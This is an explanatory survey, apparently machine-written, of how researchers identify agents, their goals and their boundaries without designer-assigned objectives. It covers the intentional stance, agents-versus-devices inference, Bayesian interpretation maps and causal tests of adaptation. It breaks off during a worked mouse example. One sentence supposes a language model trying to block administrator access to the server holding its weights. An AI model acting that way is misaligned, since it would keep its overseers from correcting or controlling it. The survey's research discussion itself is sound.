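# Identifying agents and their boundaries in AI systems without designer-assigned goals

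## The question and the distinctions it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. Usually a designer has written down the goal as a scoring rule or an instruction. Researchers in computer science, philosophy and theoretical biology have asked whether people could recognise an agent without that record and, if so, whether they could tell where it ends and its surroundings begin.

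Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that people who analyse the safety of machine-learning systems often assume which parts of a system are agents, and that a mistaken assumption can make the analysis wrong. An advanced system may combine several components, none of which is an agent on its own. Its training may also run through several phases with different goals, so the goal recorded for one phase may not describe what the whole system ends up doing.

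### The usual picture

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, has the most explicit version of the usual picture. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used textbook, call the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. The two interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a description of the environment's state, $S_t$, and selects an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, along with a new state, $S_{t+1}$, and the cycle starts again. The agent's policy is the rule by which its inputs and internal state determine its actions, possibly with some chance mixed in. Its goal is to make the sum of future rewards,

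$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T,$$

as large as possible on average, where $T$ is the final step.

One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. In the simplest version, it distinguishes two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its charger. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it. A person chose these two numbers, which fully define the robot's goal.

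Utility is closely related to reward, but a utility function, if the system has one, is part of the agent, whereas reward comes from outside it. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first published in 1995), Russell and Norvig start from a performance measure, which a designer devises to score the sequence of states the environment passes through. A utility function is the internal counterpart of that measure. It rates states of the world by how desirable they are for the agent, and some agents use it to choose actions.

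Many AI systems have no designer-assigned goals. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If the designer awards one point for each clean square at each time step, and clean squares stay clean, no other rule has a higher expected score. If the designer also deducts a point for every move, the same rule scores badly because the machine keeps moving between two clean squares. The machine is identical in both cases, so whether it acts rationally depends on the designer's performance measure, which is not part of the machine.

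The designer's choices also settle the boundary between a system and its environment. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto write that the boundary is fixed in practice once someone has selected the states, actions and rewards. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. They put a robot's motors and sensing hardware there, and would do the same with a person's muscles and skeleton. The computation of reward therefore counts as external even if it happens inside the robot's casing, since the reward defines the task. A complicated robot may contain several agents, one of which makes high-level decisions that another carries out.

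The chapter then gives an exercise about driving a car. Do the driver's actions happen at the pedals and steering wheel, where the tyres grip the road, in the muscles, or in the choice of destination? Is there a fundamental reason to prefer one of these places, or is the choice free? The chapter leaves the exercise open. This matters here because the framework doesn't supply the agent's goal or its boundary unless a person picks the task.

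### What the textbook definitions leave open

General definitions of an agent cover more than reinforcement learning, and the designer is harder to spot in them. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, such as motors or a display. They chose this wording deliberately because, they explain, the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to sort the world into agents and non-agents. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that decides to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but this wouldn't help anyone understand calculators.

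So the definition includes a viewer but does not specify who it is. This hardly matters to an engineer designing a system, who is the viewer and knows what the system is for, but it matters a great deal to someone who comes across a running system and wants to find out what it is.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, noticed that the definition makes every program an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and takes output. They reviewed about ten rival definitions, several of which add a goal. In 1994, Pattie Maes described an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment, without mentioning who set the goals. In 1995, she wrote of systems that sense and act autonomously and so realise goals or tasks "for which they are designed". A system with no designer could meet the 1994 definition but not the 1995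 one.

Franklin and Graesser define an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once and stops. A spell checker that corrects text as someone types might pass, and they admit that a thermostat and a bacterium do. The agenda need not originate with the system, since evolved drives count and so do goals "designed in by some other agent". On this reading, an agenda seems to be a system's own as long as the system itself carries it out.

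In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) object that most of these definitions explain agency in terms of sensing, action and goals, but leave those terms to intuition. They conclude that the definitions share the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. This gives a serviceable definition of an agent as a system that acts on its surroundings according to some goal or norm. A norm here is a standard that the system can fail to meet. The laws of nature are not norms in this sense because, as Barandiaran and colleagues remark, planets cannot fail to follow them.

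Newer definitions, written with language models in mind, still require a goal but mostly place it outside the agent. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent by a loop of perception, state maintenance, decision, action and feedback around a task objective. It adds that the goal conditions a particular run but is not a component of the agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action while running, in an environment that nobody has fully specified. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) define agency as autonomy in the means to a goal that someone has specified, and distinguish it from autonomy in ends, in which a system generates its own goals. People who build such systems can reasonably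 use these definitions, because they know who supplied the task.

### Whose goals

Suppose the can-collecting robot stops searching and heads for the charger. Its designer attached a reward of −3 to an empty battery, so the robot is serving a designer-assigned goal, one that a system has because its makers or users specified it. A visitor who has never seen the reward table could still predict the robot rather well by supposing that it wants to keep its battery charged. This is an ascribed goal, which an observer attributes to a system to explain or predict it. The robot would have an own goal only if the norm of keeping its battery charged arose from its own organisation, regardless of who built it, perhaps as a living cell must take in nutrients or cease to exist.

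The trip to the charger looks the same whether the goal is designer-assigned, ascribed, or the system's own, but a different kind of fact would make each description true. For a designer-assigned goal, the fact is what the specification says, and for an ascribed goal, it is whether the attribution is useful. A goal of the system's own would have to show up in the organization that holds the system together, and whether any machine has such a goal is disputed.

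Goals are easy to ascribe. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) observe in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can credit a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Anyone who relies on ascription therefore needs a way to tell meaningful attributions from empty ones. Behaviour alone may not provide it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes a circular problem in which outward behaviour, if it is the only evidence for agency, becomes the marker of agency in practice, so that a good mimic is counted as an agent.

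A method that does without designer-assigned goals can still define agents by their goals. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems whose outputs are moved by reasons, but the experimenter need not know beforehand which part of a system makes decisions or what it is optimising. The experimenter changes the consequences of the system's actions and checks whether its behaviour adapts. Under certain assumptions, an algorithm can then infer from the results which variables represent decisions and which represent the objectives behind them. Barandiaran and colleagues are stricter, accepting a goal inferred by an observer only if the norm also belongs to the system itself.

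### Where a system ends, and whether it is an agent

Finding a boundary is different from finding an agent, though many authors look for both at once. Martin Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), separates the two. It proposes to identify entities as patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Biehl notes that a soap bubble has this property but is not an agent. The thesis also formally defines action and perception for such entities, but it leaves the pursuit of goals undefined, so its definitions can identify entities but not which of them pursue goals.

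A definition can also identify something like a goal without identifying which part of the system has it. In 2020 Alex Flint described an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. Kenton and colleagues object that this does not settle which part of the optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment.

An account can be independent of the designer, of any observer, or of both. It is independent of the designer if someone can apply it without knowing what the designer intended. Independence of any observer is harder to achieve, because the verdict must not depend on choices made by the person applying the account, such as which quantities to measure or where to draw the line around the system. A biologist studying a bacterium, for example, has no designer to consult but still has to decide which chemicals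 to track.

Kenton and colleagues claim only that their account of agency does not depend on the designer. They acknowledge, in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote, that any agent they discover is relative to the variables in their causal model, which a person picks. Abel and colleagues argue that no account can avoid this relativity, because every judgment of agency relies on a reference frame, by which they mean prior choices of boundary, causal variables, and what counts as pursuing a goal or adapting to circumstances.

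Barandiaran and colleagues argue, in contrast, that a genuine agent must distinguish itself from its environment. An observer may group a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp as "the workplace", but no process in those objects binds them into a unit. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would also be an agent and would need another observer, and the explanation would never end.

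### Five test cases and four families of answer

The disagreement is easier to follow with particular systems in view.

- A thermostat turns the heating on or off by comparing the temperature of a room with a setting that a person chose.
- A rock in a pipe happens to be exactly the right size to block the flow of water.
- A bacterium swims towards food by following the concentration of a nutrient, and nobody designed it.
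- A trained policy that no longer learns goes on acting as its training left it, whatever now follows from its actions.
- A language model with tools receives a task from a person and calls on other software to carry it out.

One family of answers treats agency as a useful interpretation, so that a system is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires helps somebody predict it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this strategy the intentional stance. A second family uses causal tests, and counts a system as an agent if different consequences of its actions would lead it to change its policy. A third, with roots in theoretical biology, looks for organisational closure, in which a system's processes depend on and enable one another and so keep the whole going. Its proponents hold that such a system can have norms of its own. The fourth family starts with the boundary and looks for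 it in statistical or causal structure. One example is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. Finding a boundary, such as that of a soap bubble, leaves open whether the thing inside is an agent.

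## Agency as an interpretation an observer finds useful

An engineer can predict a thermostat's behavior by following its circuit, or by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and has noticed that the room is at 18. Dennett held that to have beliefs and goals is just to behave in ways that such suppositions predict reliably and in many circumstances. An observer who accepts this can ascribe goals to a system without reading the designer's notes or looking inside it. The dispute is over how much an observer's success in ascribing goals can prove.

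### Three stances

Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system such as a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics to calculate what the machine's circuits will do. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the machine works as its makers intended and works out the next move from its program. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the machine as a rational player that wants to win, looks for the best move and expects the machine to play it. People take this stance all the time because it works, according to the review *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, and Dennett sometimes applies it even to a thermostat.

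The design stance is little use to someone who doesn't know what a system is for. The intentional stance doesn't require that knowledge, and it can be much simpler to use than a physical description. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas an opponent can predict a good deal about its play from the short description "it wants to win at Go". Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground is less useful, because it leaves unexplained why the stone follows a parabola, which can be derived directly from Newton's laws.

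An interpretation that helps an observer predict can also capture something outside the observer's mind. Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers* argues this about belief, keeping something from each of two views. A realist thinks that whether someone has a belief is like whether they have a virus, an internal matter of fact about which outsiders make educated guesses. An interpretationist thinks it is more like whether someone has style or talent. Dennett supports his position with a story about Martians, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. The Martians are such good physicists that they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones days ahead by tracking particles, without ever treating a human as a believer. Dennett argues that they would still be missing something. A broker can place the same order by telephone, by letter or by shouting across a room. These events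 have almost nothing physical in common, yet they have the same effect on the market, and the Martians could not explain why unless they saw the broker as someone who wants to buy shares.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tied this idea to compression. He argued that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them item by item. He used the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid, and a person who tracks them can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell. Gliders are therefore real, even though the rule doesn't mention them. Dennett thought beliefs and desires were real in the same way, and compared them to centres of gravity. He also accepted that if two rival sets of beliefs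 and desires made equally good sense of everything a creature did, no deeper fact would decide between them.

This position is strong because it applies to bacteria, people and trained networks regardless of who made them, allows agency to come in degrees, and explains why talk of goals is so useful without adding anything to the physical world. It also offers, at least in outline, a test that compares how well each stance predicts a system's behavior.

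### Agents and devices compared

Orseau and colleagues turned the outline into a calculation. They start with an already identified system that receives an input $x$ and returns an output $y$ at each step, so their method doesn't look for a boundary. They leave out the design stance and set up two families of hypotheses. A device hypothesis directly specifies how outputs depend on inputs and on what went before. With an agent hypothesis, the observer assumes a goal, works out which actions would best achieve it, and predicts that the system will choose one of them, apart from occasional errors.

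Each family has a likelihood, which is the average probability that its members give to the observed outputs, weighted by how plausible each member was beforehand. Write $M_g$ for the likelihood of the agent family and $M_d$ for that of the device family. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

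A small robot in a corridor with a light at the right-hand end can move left or right at each step, and it moves right ten times in a row. An observer who thinks the robot seeks the light but occasionally slips might give each move to the right a probability of 0.9. The ten moves then have probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. If each move were a coin flip, they would have probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. If these are the only two hypotheses and they start out equally likely, the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.001), which is more than 99 per cent.

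But a machine whose wheels only turn one way would also have moved right ten times. The result changes once the observer admits a device hypothesis of this sort:

| Device hypotheses admitted | Probability they give to the ten moves | Resulting probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| Coin flip and "always go right" (correct 9 times in 10), equally weighted | 0.175 | 0.67 |
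| "Always go right" (correct 9 times in 10) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| "Always go right" without error | 1 | 0.26 |

The robot made the same ten moves in every row. The starting odds matter too. An observer who initially thought that only one robot in ten was an agent would end up 97.5 per cent confident that this one was an agent if the alternative were the coin flip, but 10 per cent confident if the alternative were the rule that goes right nine times in ten. In the second case, both hypotheses predict the ten moves equally well, so the moves don't change the odds.

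Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. Each agent hypothesis gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each device hypothesis was a table that determines the next move from the last move and the kind of cell directly ahead. There are about $10^{14}$ such tables if each entry is a single move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device family predicted the path better by a factor of more than 200 million. When it ran directly to the magenta balloon, the agent family predicted better by a factor of about 900. The triangle was also classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because the route was hard to reproduce with a table. The formula has no category for "neither", so a random walk of 100 steps was classified as a device with probability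 0.92, although neither family predicted it well.

One path shows how much the result depends on the list of hypotheses. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. When the agent hypotheses allowed only a single goal for the whole path, the device hypotheses predicted it better by a factor of about a trillion. When Orseau and colleagues also included agents that occasionally change goals, the agent hypotheses predicted the same path better than the devices by a factor of several hundred trillion. The two families also had different resources, since the devices reacted to one cell at a time, while the experimenters solved the entire maze to work out what each goal required. A device with access to its position could reproduce any of these routes, but it would need a much longer table.

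Orseau and colleagues discuss a less arbitrary choice, which is to admit every rule that a computer could follow and give a rule whose shortest program is $\ell$ bits long a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. This strongly favours short programs, but some of these contain a general-purpose planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding the fixed length of the planner. Penalising programs that take a long time to run weakens this effect. However, the agent hypotheses are not penalised for the time that planning takes, and the researchers warn that everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest weighting a goal of length $\ell$ by $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$, which doubles the penalty for each bit of the goal's description. They acknowledge that their result depends on such choices, and call it a subjective probability that reflects the observer's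 biases and background knowledge.

### Beliefs that a machine's states could stand for

Another way to make Dennett's idea precise is to ask whether an interpretation is consistent, rather than whether it predicts better than physics. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, begin with a machine whose internal state changes as inputs arrive. An interpretation of the machine has two main parts. One is a model of how some hidden feature of the world, $h$, produces inputs, $s$. The other is an interpretation map, $\psi$, which assigns to each internal state $y$ a set of probabilities for $h$. These probabilities are what the machine "believes" when it is in that state.

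The map can't be arbitrary, because beliefs should change in the right way when evidence comes in. In the simplest case, where the hidden feature stays fixed, suppose that the machine is in state $y$, receives input $s$ and moves to state $y'$. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs assigned to $y'$ are the ones that Bayes' rule would produce from the beliefs assigned to $y$:

$$\psi(h \mid y') = \frac{\psi(h \mid y)\, p(s \mid h)}{\sum_{k} \psi(k \mid y)\, p(s \mid k)}.$$

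This must hold for every transition the machine can make, except those that follow an input to which the interpretation assigned zero probability.

One of their examples is a machine that keeps tallies of heads and tails, both starting at 1. An observer can read the machine as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias. After three heads and one tail the tallies are 4 and 2, and on this reading the machine expects heads next with probability 4/6, or about 0.67. The observer can also read the machine as working out which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads three times in four or one that lands heads one time in four. Each head triples the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin and each tail divides them by three, so if the odds started even, they are now 9 to 1. On this reading the machine expects heads next with probability 0.70. Both readings satisfy the equation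 at every step, but they attribute different beliefs to the same two tallies.

Virgo and colleagues conclude that studying a machine's internal dynamics is not enough to find the correct interpretation. In a footnote, they leave open that wider facts could settle it, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for. If so, identifying an agent may require knowing about its designer or its history. The dynamics do limit how some machines can be interpreted. If a finite-state machine can pass from any state to any other on any input, every consistent interpretation gives it the same beliefs in all of its states, so it cannot be interpreted as learning. The definition of a consistent interpretation does not refer to the machine's actual surroundings, so a consistent interpretation may credit the machine with false beliefs.

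*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects interpretation maps with an old idea from control theory, that a controller able to cancel out disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. The paper notes that the connection is not obvious, because a "model" in that tradition is quite different from a model in Bayesian statistics.

An agent has goals and takes actions as well as updating its beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) covers all three by interpreting a machine as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden, sensors give clues about it, and a reward depends on the state and the action. A machine counts as solving a POMDP if its states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about the hidden state and it always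 outputs the best action given those beliefs. In the paper's worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that changes with each input. The machine outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. An observer can read the number as the probability that the world is in a particular one of two hidden states. In a textbook problem from the 1970s, action 2 becomes the better choice exactly when that probability reaches 0.1188.

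The machine never receives the rewards in this problem, and the rewards and hidden states need not exist outside the mathematics. Biehl and Virgo therefore apply the word "agent" to a system paired with an interpretation of it. They describe this as one example of a definition, with strong restrictions. The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule exactly, which probably excludes every animal, and someone must already have decided which part of the world is the machine.

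### Goals and beliefs read from behaviour alone

The two papers on formalising the intentional stance ignore internal states and consider only what an outsider could observe. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist studying a robot built by someone else for an unknown purpose. To make the theorist's position as favourable as possible, they assume the theorist knows the robot's entire policy, including how it would respond to any sequence of inputs over any number of trials. The theorist then asks whether the robot acts as an ideal agent with some goal would.

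The theorist tries out what the paper calls teleo-environments, which are imaginary worlds that respond to the robot's actions, send it sensor readings and, at some steps, register a success that the robot can't observe directly. If no other policy would have a better chance than the robot's of achieving at least one success in such a world, the theorist may consistently say that the robot believes it is in that world and is trying to bring about that success, regardless of what its real environment is like.

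The attributed beliefs also have to develop sensibly over time, and what counts as sensible depends on the attributed goal. Suppose the robot's first step leads to world X if it succeeds and to world Y if it fails, X is nine times as likely as Y, and the robot can't tell which world it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B a first success in Y. An agent that needs only one success should choose B, because in X it already has what it wanted. It therefore acts as though it were certain of being in Y, the less likely world. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule if the update also assumes that success hasn't happened yet, and they call this value-laden filtering. An observer who supposed that the robot wanted two successes would attribute different beliefs to it on the same evidence.

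*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper, contains the proofs. Its central result is that a policy is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses between actions at random. If a policy that randomises between two actions is optimal, both actions must be equally good, so a policy that always picks one of them is optimal too. Conversely, for any deterministic policy, there is a possible world in which any departure from it destroys every chance of success, so that policy is the only optimal one in that world.

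So a rock that sits in a pipe behaves exactly like an ideal agent that believes it will fail if it moves. Behaving optimally for some goal therefore does not distinguish agents from rocks. McGregor and colleagues call this result a no-go theorem of sorts and name *Agents and Devices* as an approach that has to overcome it. In their view, Orseau and colleagues assumed from the outset that agents and devices form two well-defined classes, and the theorem casts doubt on whether anyone can separate them in principle.

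McGregor and colleagues describe the limits of this doubt. Dennett claimed that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, and their framework can't express this because it determines only which attributions are consistent, not which are good. They suspect that it lacks a treatment of bounded rationality, the study of how to decide well with limited memory or computing power. Such limits can change which policy is best. For a driver who must leave a road at the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether the first has gone by, the only optimal policy available without memory is to choose at random whether to exit.

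### Every behaviour fits some goal

The same difficulty is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a system act and tries to infer the reward that the system is maximising. If the reward is zero in every state, the sum of future rewards is zero whatever the system does, so every policy is optimal. A zero reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour. So is any other constant reward when the number of steps is fixed.

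Ruling out constant rewards doesn't help much, because a reward of 1 for whatever the system in fact does next, and 0 for anything else, makes the observed behaviour the only optimal one. This is the same trick as the rock's rigged world, applied to the reward. Many more sensible candidates lie between these two extremes. The robot that leaves its search for drink cans and drives to the charger may want a full battery and know where the charger is. It may also want cans and believe, wrongly, that someone has left a pile of them next to the charger. An observer has to know either the robot's beliefs or its desires to infer the other from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment is known and searches only for the reward, and McGregor and colleagues call even that problem famously underspecified. The theorist in their own account has to infer both beliefs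 and desires.

If a system were an agent whenever some goal fit its behavior, everything would be an agent and the word would be useless. Defenders of the interpretive view therefore have to explain why some fits matter more than others.

One answer is to require that the interpretation be simple. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a physical system properly instantiates a pattern when a short program can compute the interpretation from the system's physical states. He offers this as a more firmly realist version of Dennett's account. The rigged world does poorly by this standard, because its description must include all the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The $2^{-\ell}$ weights in *Agents and Devices* penalise it for the same reason. This penalty seems to meet much of the no-go theorem's challenge, because the theorem shows that a goal always exists but not that a short one does.

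Simplicity alone, however, isn't enough to choose an interpretation. "It wants to stay where it is" is a very short description of a rock, and the two readings of the tallying machine are both short. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. This matters less as the record of behaviour gets longer, because a translation between two languages has a fixed length, but for ten moves in a corridor the choice of language could easily determine which description is shorter.

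The rock case needs a second answer, predictive gain. Saying that the rock wants to stay put predicts nothing beyond what "it stays put" already predicts. A zero reward is even less useful, because it makes every action equally good and so gives the observer no reason to expect one over another. The observer should therefore credit a goal only with what it adds to the predictions of the best available alternative, preferably on behaviour the observer hadn't seen when choosing the goal. This rules out both empty goals and goals rigged to fit behaviour already seen. The thermostat remains a borderline case, as Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, think it should, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same things.

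The phrase "best available" makes the test depend on the observer. Dennett's Martians can already predict behavior perfectly from physics, so the intentional stance makes their descriptions shorter but no more accurate. Whether attributing a goal is worthwhile then depends on how much computation the observer has. Someone who rejects this dependence can use compression instead, measuring how much the goal shortens a description of the behavior. That saving is the same for everyone who uses the same descriptive language, but the choice of language needs to be defended.

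### What a measure of goal-directedness measures

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that predictive measures can't be objective. They mainly criticise maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores how well a system's decisions fit the assumption that it is optimising a particular goal. Their example is a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese in a grid. If the grid has no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse that is searching looks no different from one that is wandering. The two also look the same if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

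These cases are weaker objections to the measure than they appear. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the measure gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the goal. Zero seems a fair score for behaviour that carries no information about what the mouse wants. They reply that whether the mouse "affects" its fate depends on how the modeller describes the situation. That is true, but a modeller can state the description and let others check it.

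Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, food in general, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. In a bare grid, all of these goals would lead to the same run. Any goal an observer writes down has more specific versions that fit the evidence so far equally well, and a method that scores goals from a list can only find goals on the list. Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse with a language model that may be trying to block administrator access to the server that holds its weights. The same ambiguity would arise there, and how the model behaves in other situations depends on which description of its goal is right.

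Adding a second mouse makes the modelling harder. If both mice want the cheese and each can watch the other, a step away from it may be a bluff. To judge whether the step serves the goal, the modeller has to work out what each mouse expects the other to expect, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. The authors conclude that goals are not directly encoded, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment doesn't adequately support this conclusion. A network that sorts points into two groups has a task but hardly pursues a goal,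 and the authors allow that the failure could come from the kind of classifier they used. Their better argument concerns a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow. Cheese is its goal partly because the yellow things around it are cheese, and inspecting the mouse alone would not reveal that.

They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the framework someone has used to model it, not a property of the system. They don't reject such measures, but they want researchers to state their assumptions openly, and they recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. Their conclusion is close to the view of Abel and colleagues that every judgment of agency relies on a reference frame. It is also closer to Dennett than the title suggests. He held that there are facts about how well each attribution of beliefs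 and desires works, but he never claimed that one set was the true one. Observers can't find the goals, the alternatives and the weights by examining the system, but once two observers have agreed on them, they will calculate the same score, and they can both be wrong about it.

Observers can narrow the choice by experiment. Many of the questions about the mouse describe experiments, such as swapping the cheese for another kind or locking it away until tomorrow. In the corridor, an observer could move the light to the left-hand end. If the robot now goes left ten times, the rule "always go right" gives those moves a probability of one in ten billion, and the evidence favours the light-seeking hypothesis over that rule by a factor of about 3.5 billion. But another device rule, "move towards the brighter side", predicts every move in both halves of the experiment exactly as well as the goal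 does. Further tests of this kind won't always settle the choice, since the theorist whom McGregor and colleagues imagine already knows how the robot would respond to every possible input and still finds many goals that fit. An experimenter who changed what the robot's actions lead to, and let it develop a new policy in response, would collect evidence that no record of a fixed policy contains.

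## Agency as adaptation to consequences

Suppose someone crosses the wires in the corridor robot, so that the command to move right makes it move left. If the robot practises for a while and then starts giving the opposite command, it has changed its policy because its actions have different consequences. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy in this way if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent on this definition, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock in the pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

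To apply this definition, an experimenter needs a precise way to describe how actions affect the world, and some means of changing it.

### Causal models and mechanism variables

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from some of the other variables and from random influences outside the model. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's equation depends on the first. An intervention replaces one or more equations. The simplest kind, written $\mathrm{do}(Y=y)$, sets $Y$ to $y$ regardless of its usual causes. A soft intervention replaces the equation with one that may still depend on those causes. Interventions can show whether one variable causes another, which observation alone may not. For example, a low barometer reading usually comes before rain, but moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather.

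Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row. $D$ is its choice to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite one. $X$ is the square where it ends up. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows run from $D$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $U$.

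$D$, $X$ and $U$ are object-level variables, which describe what happens in one run of the game. Kenton and colleagues give each one a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which sets how the object-level variable depends on its causes. $\tilde{X}$ is the iciness of the floor, given by $p$, and $\tilde{U}$ is the placement of the cheese, given by $q$. $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy.

Much research on causality assumes that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. For example, countries differ in altitude, but the physical law by which temperature depends on altitude is the same in all of them. Agents violate this assumption because their policies depend on how the world responds to their actions. If a change to the ice changes the mouse's policy, the model must include an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$. Arrows like this one are the method's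 evidence that an agent is present.

The mouse can adapt only to changes it can learn about, so Kenton and colleagues imagine it playing the game repeatedly and adjusting its policy between runs. In an object-level intervention, the experimenter alters the ice for a single run after the mouse has settled into a habit. The mouse has no way of knowing about the change and acts as before. In a mechanism intervention, the experimenter applies the change to every run, so the mouse can learn about it from earlier runs and adjust. To measure the policy itself, the experimenter waits until learning has finished and observes many runs.

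### How the mouse reveals its decision

A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways. It can keep its footing when the cheese is on the right, or slip when the cheese is on the left:

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

Going left succeeds with probability $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$, so a mouse that wants the cheese should go right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the two probabilities swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if the experimenter instead makes the floor so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side three times in four.

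| Stays on course ($p$) | Cheese on the right ($q$) | Success going right | Success going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.35 | right |

If the mouse's behaviour follows the last column, its policy responds to both the cheese and the ice. In the bottom row, moving the cheese slightly, from 0.9 to 0.8, doesn't change which direction is better, so a perfectly rational mouse would behave as before, and an experimenter who tried only this intervention would miss the agent.

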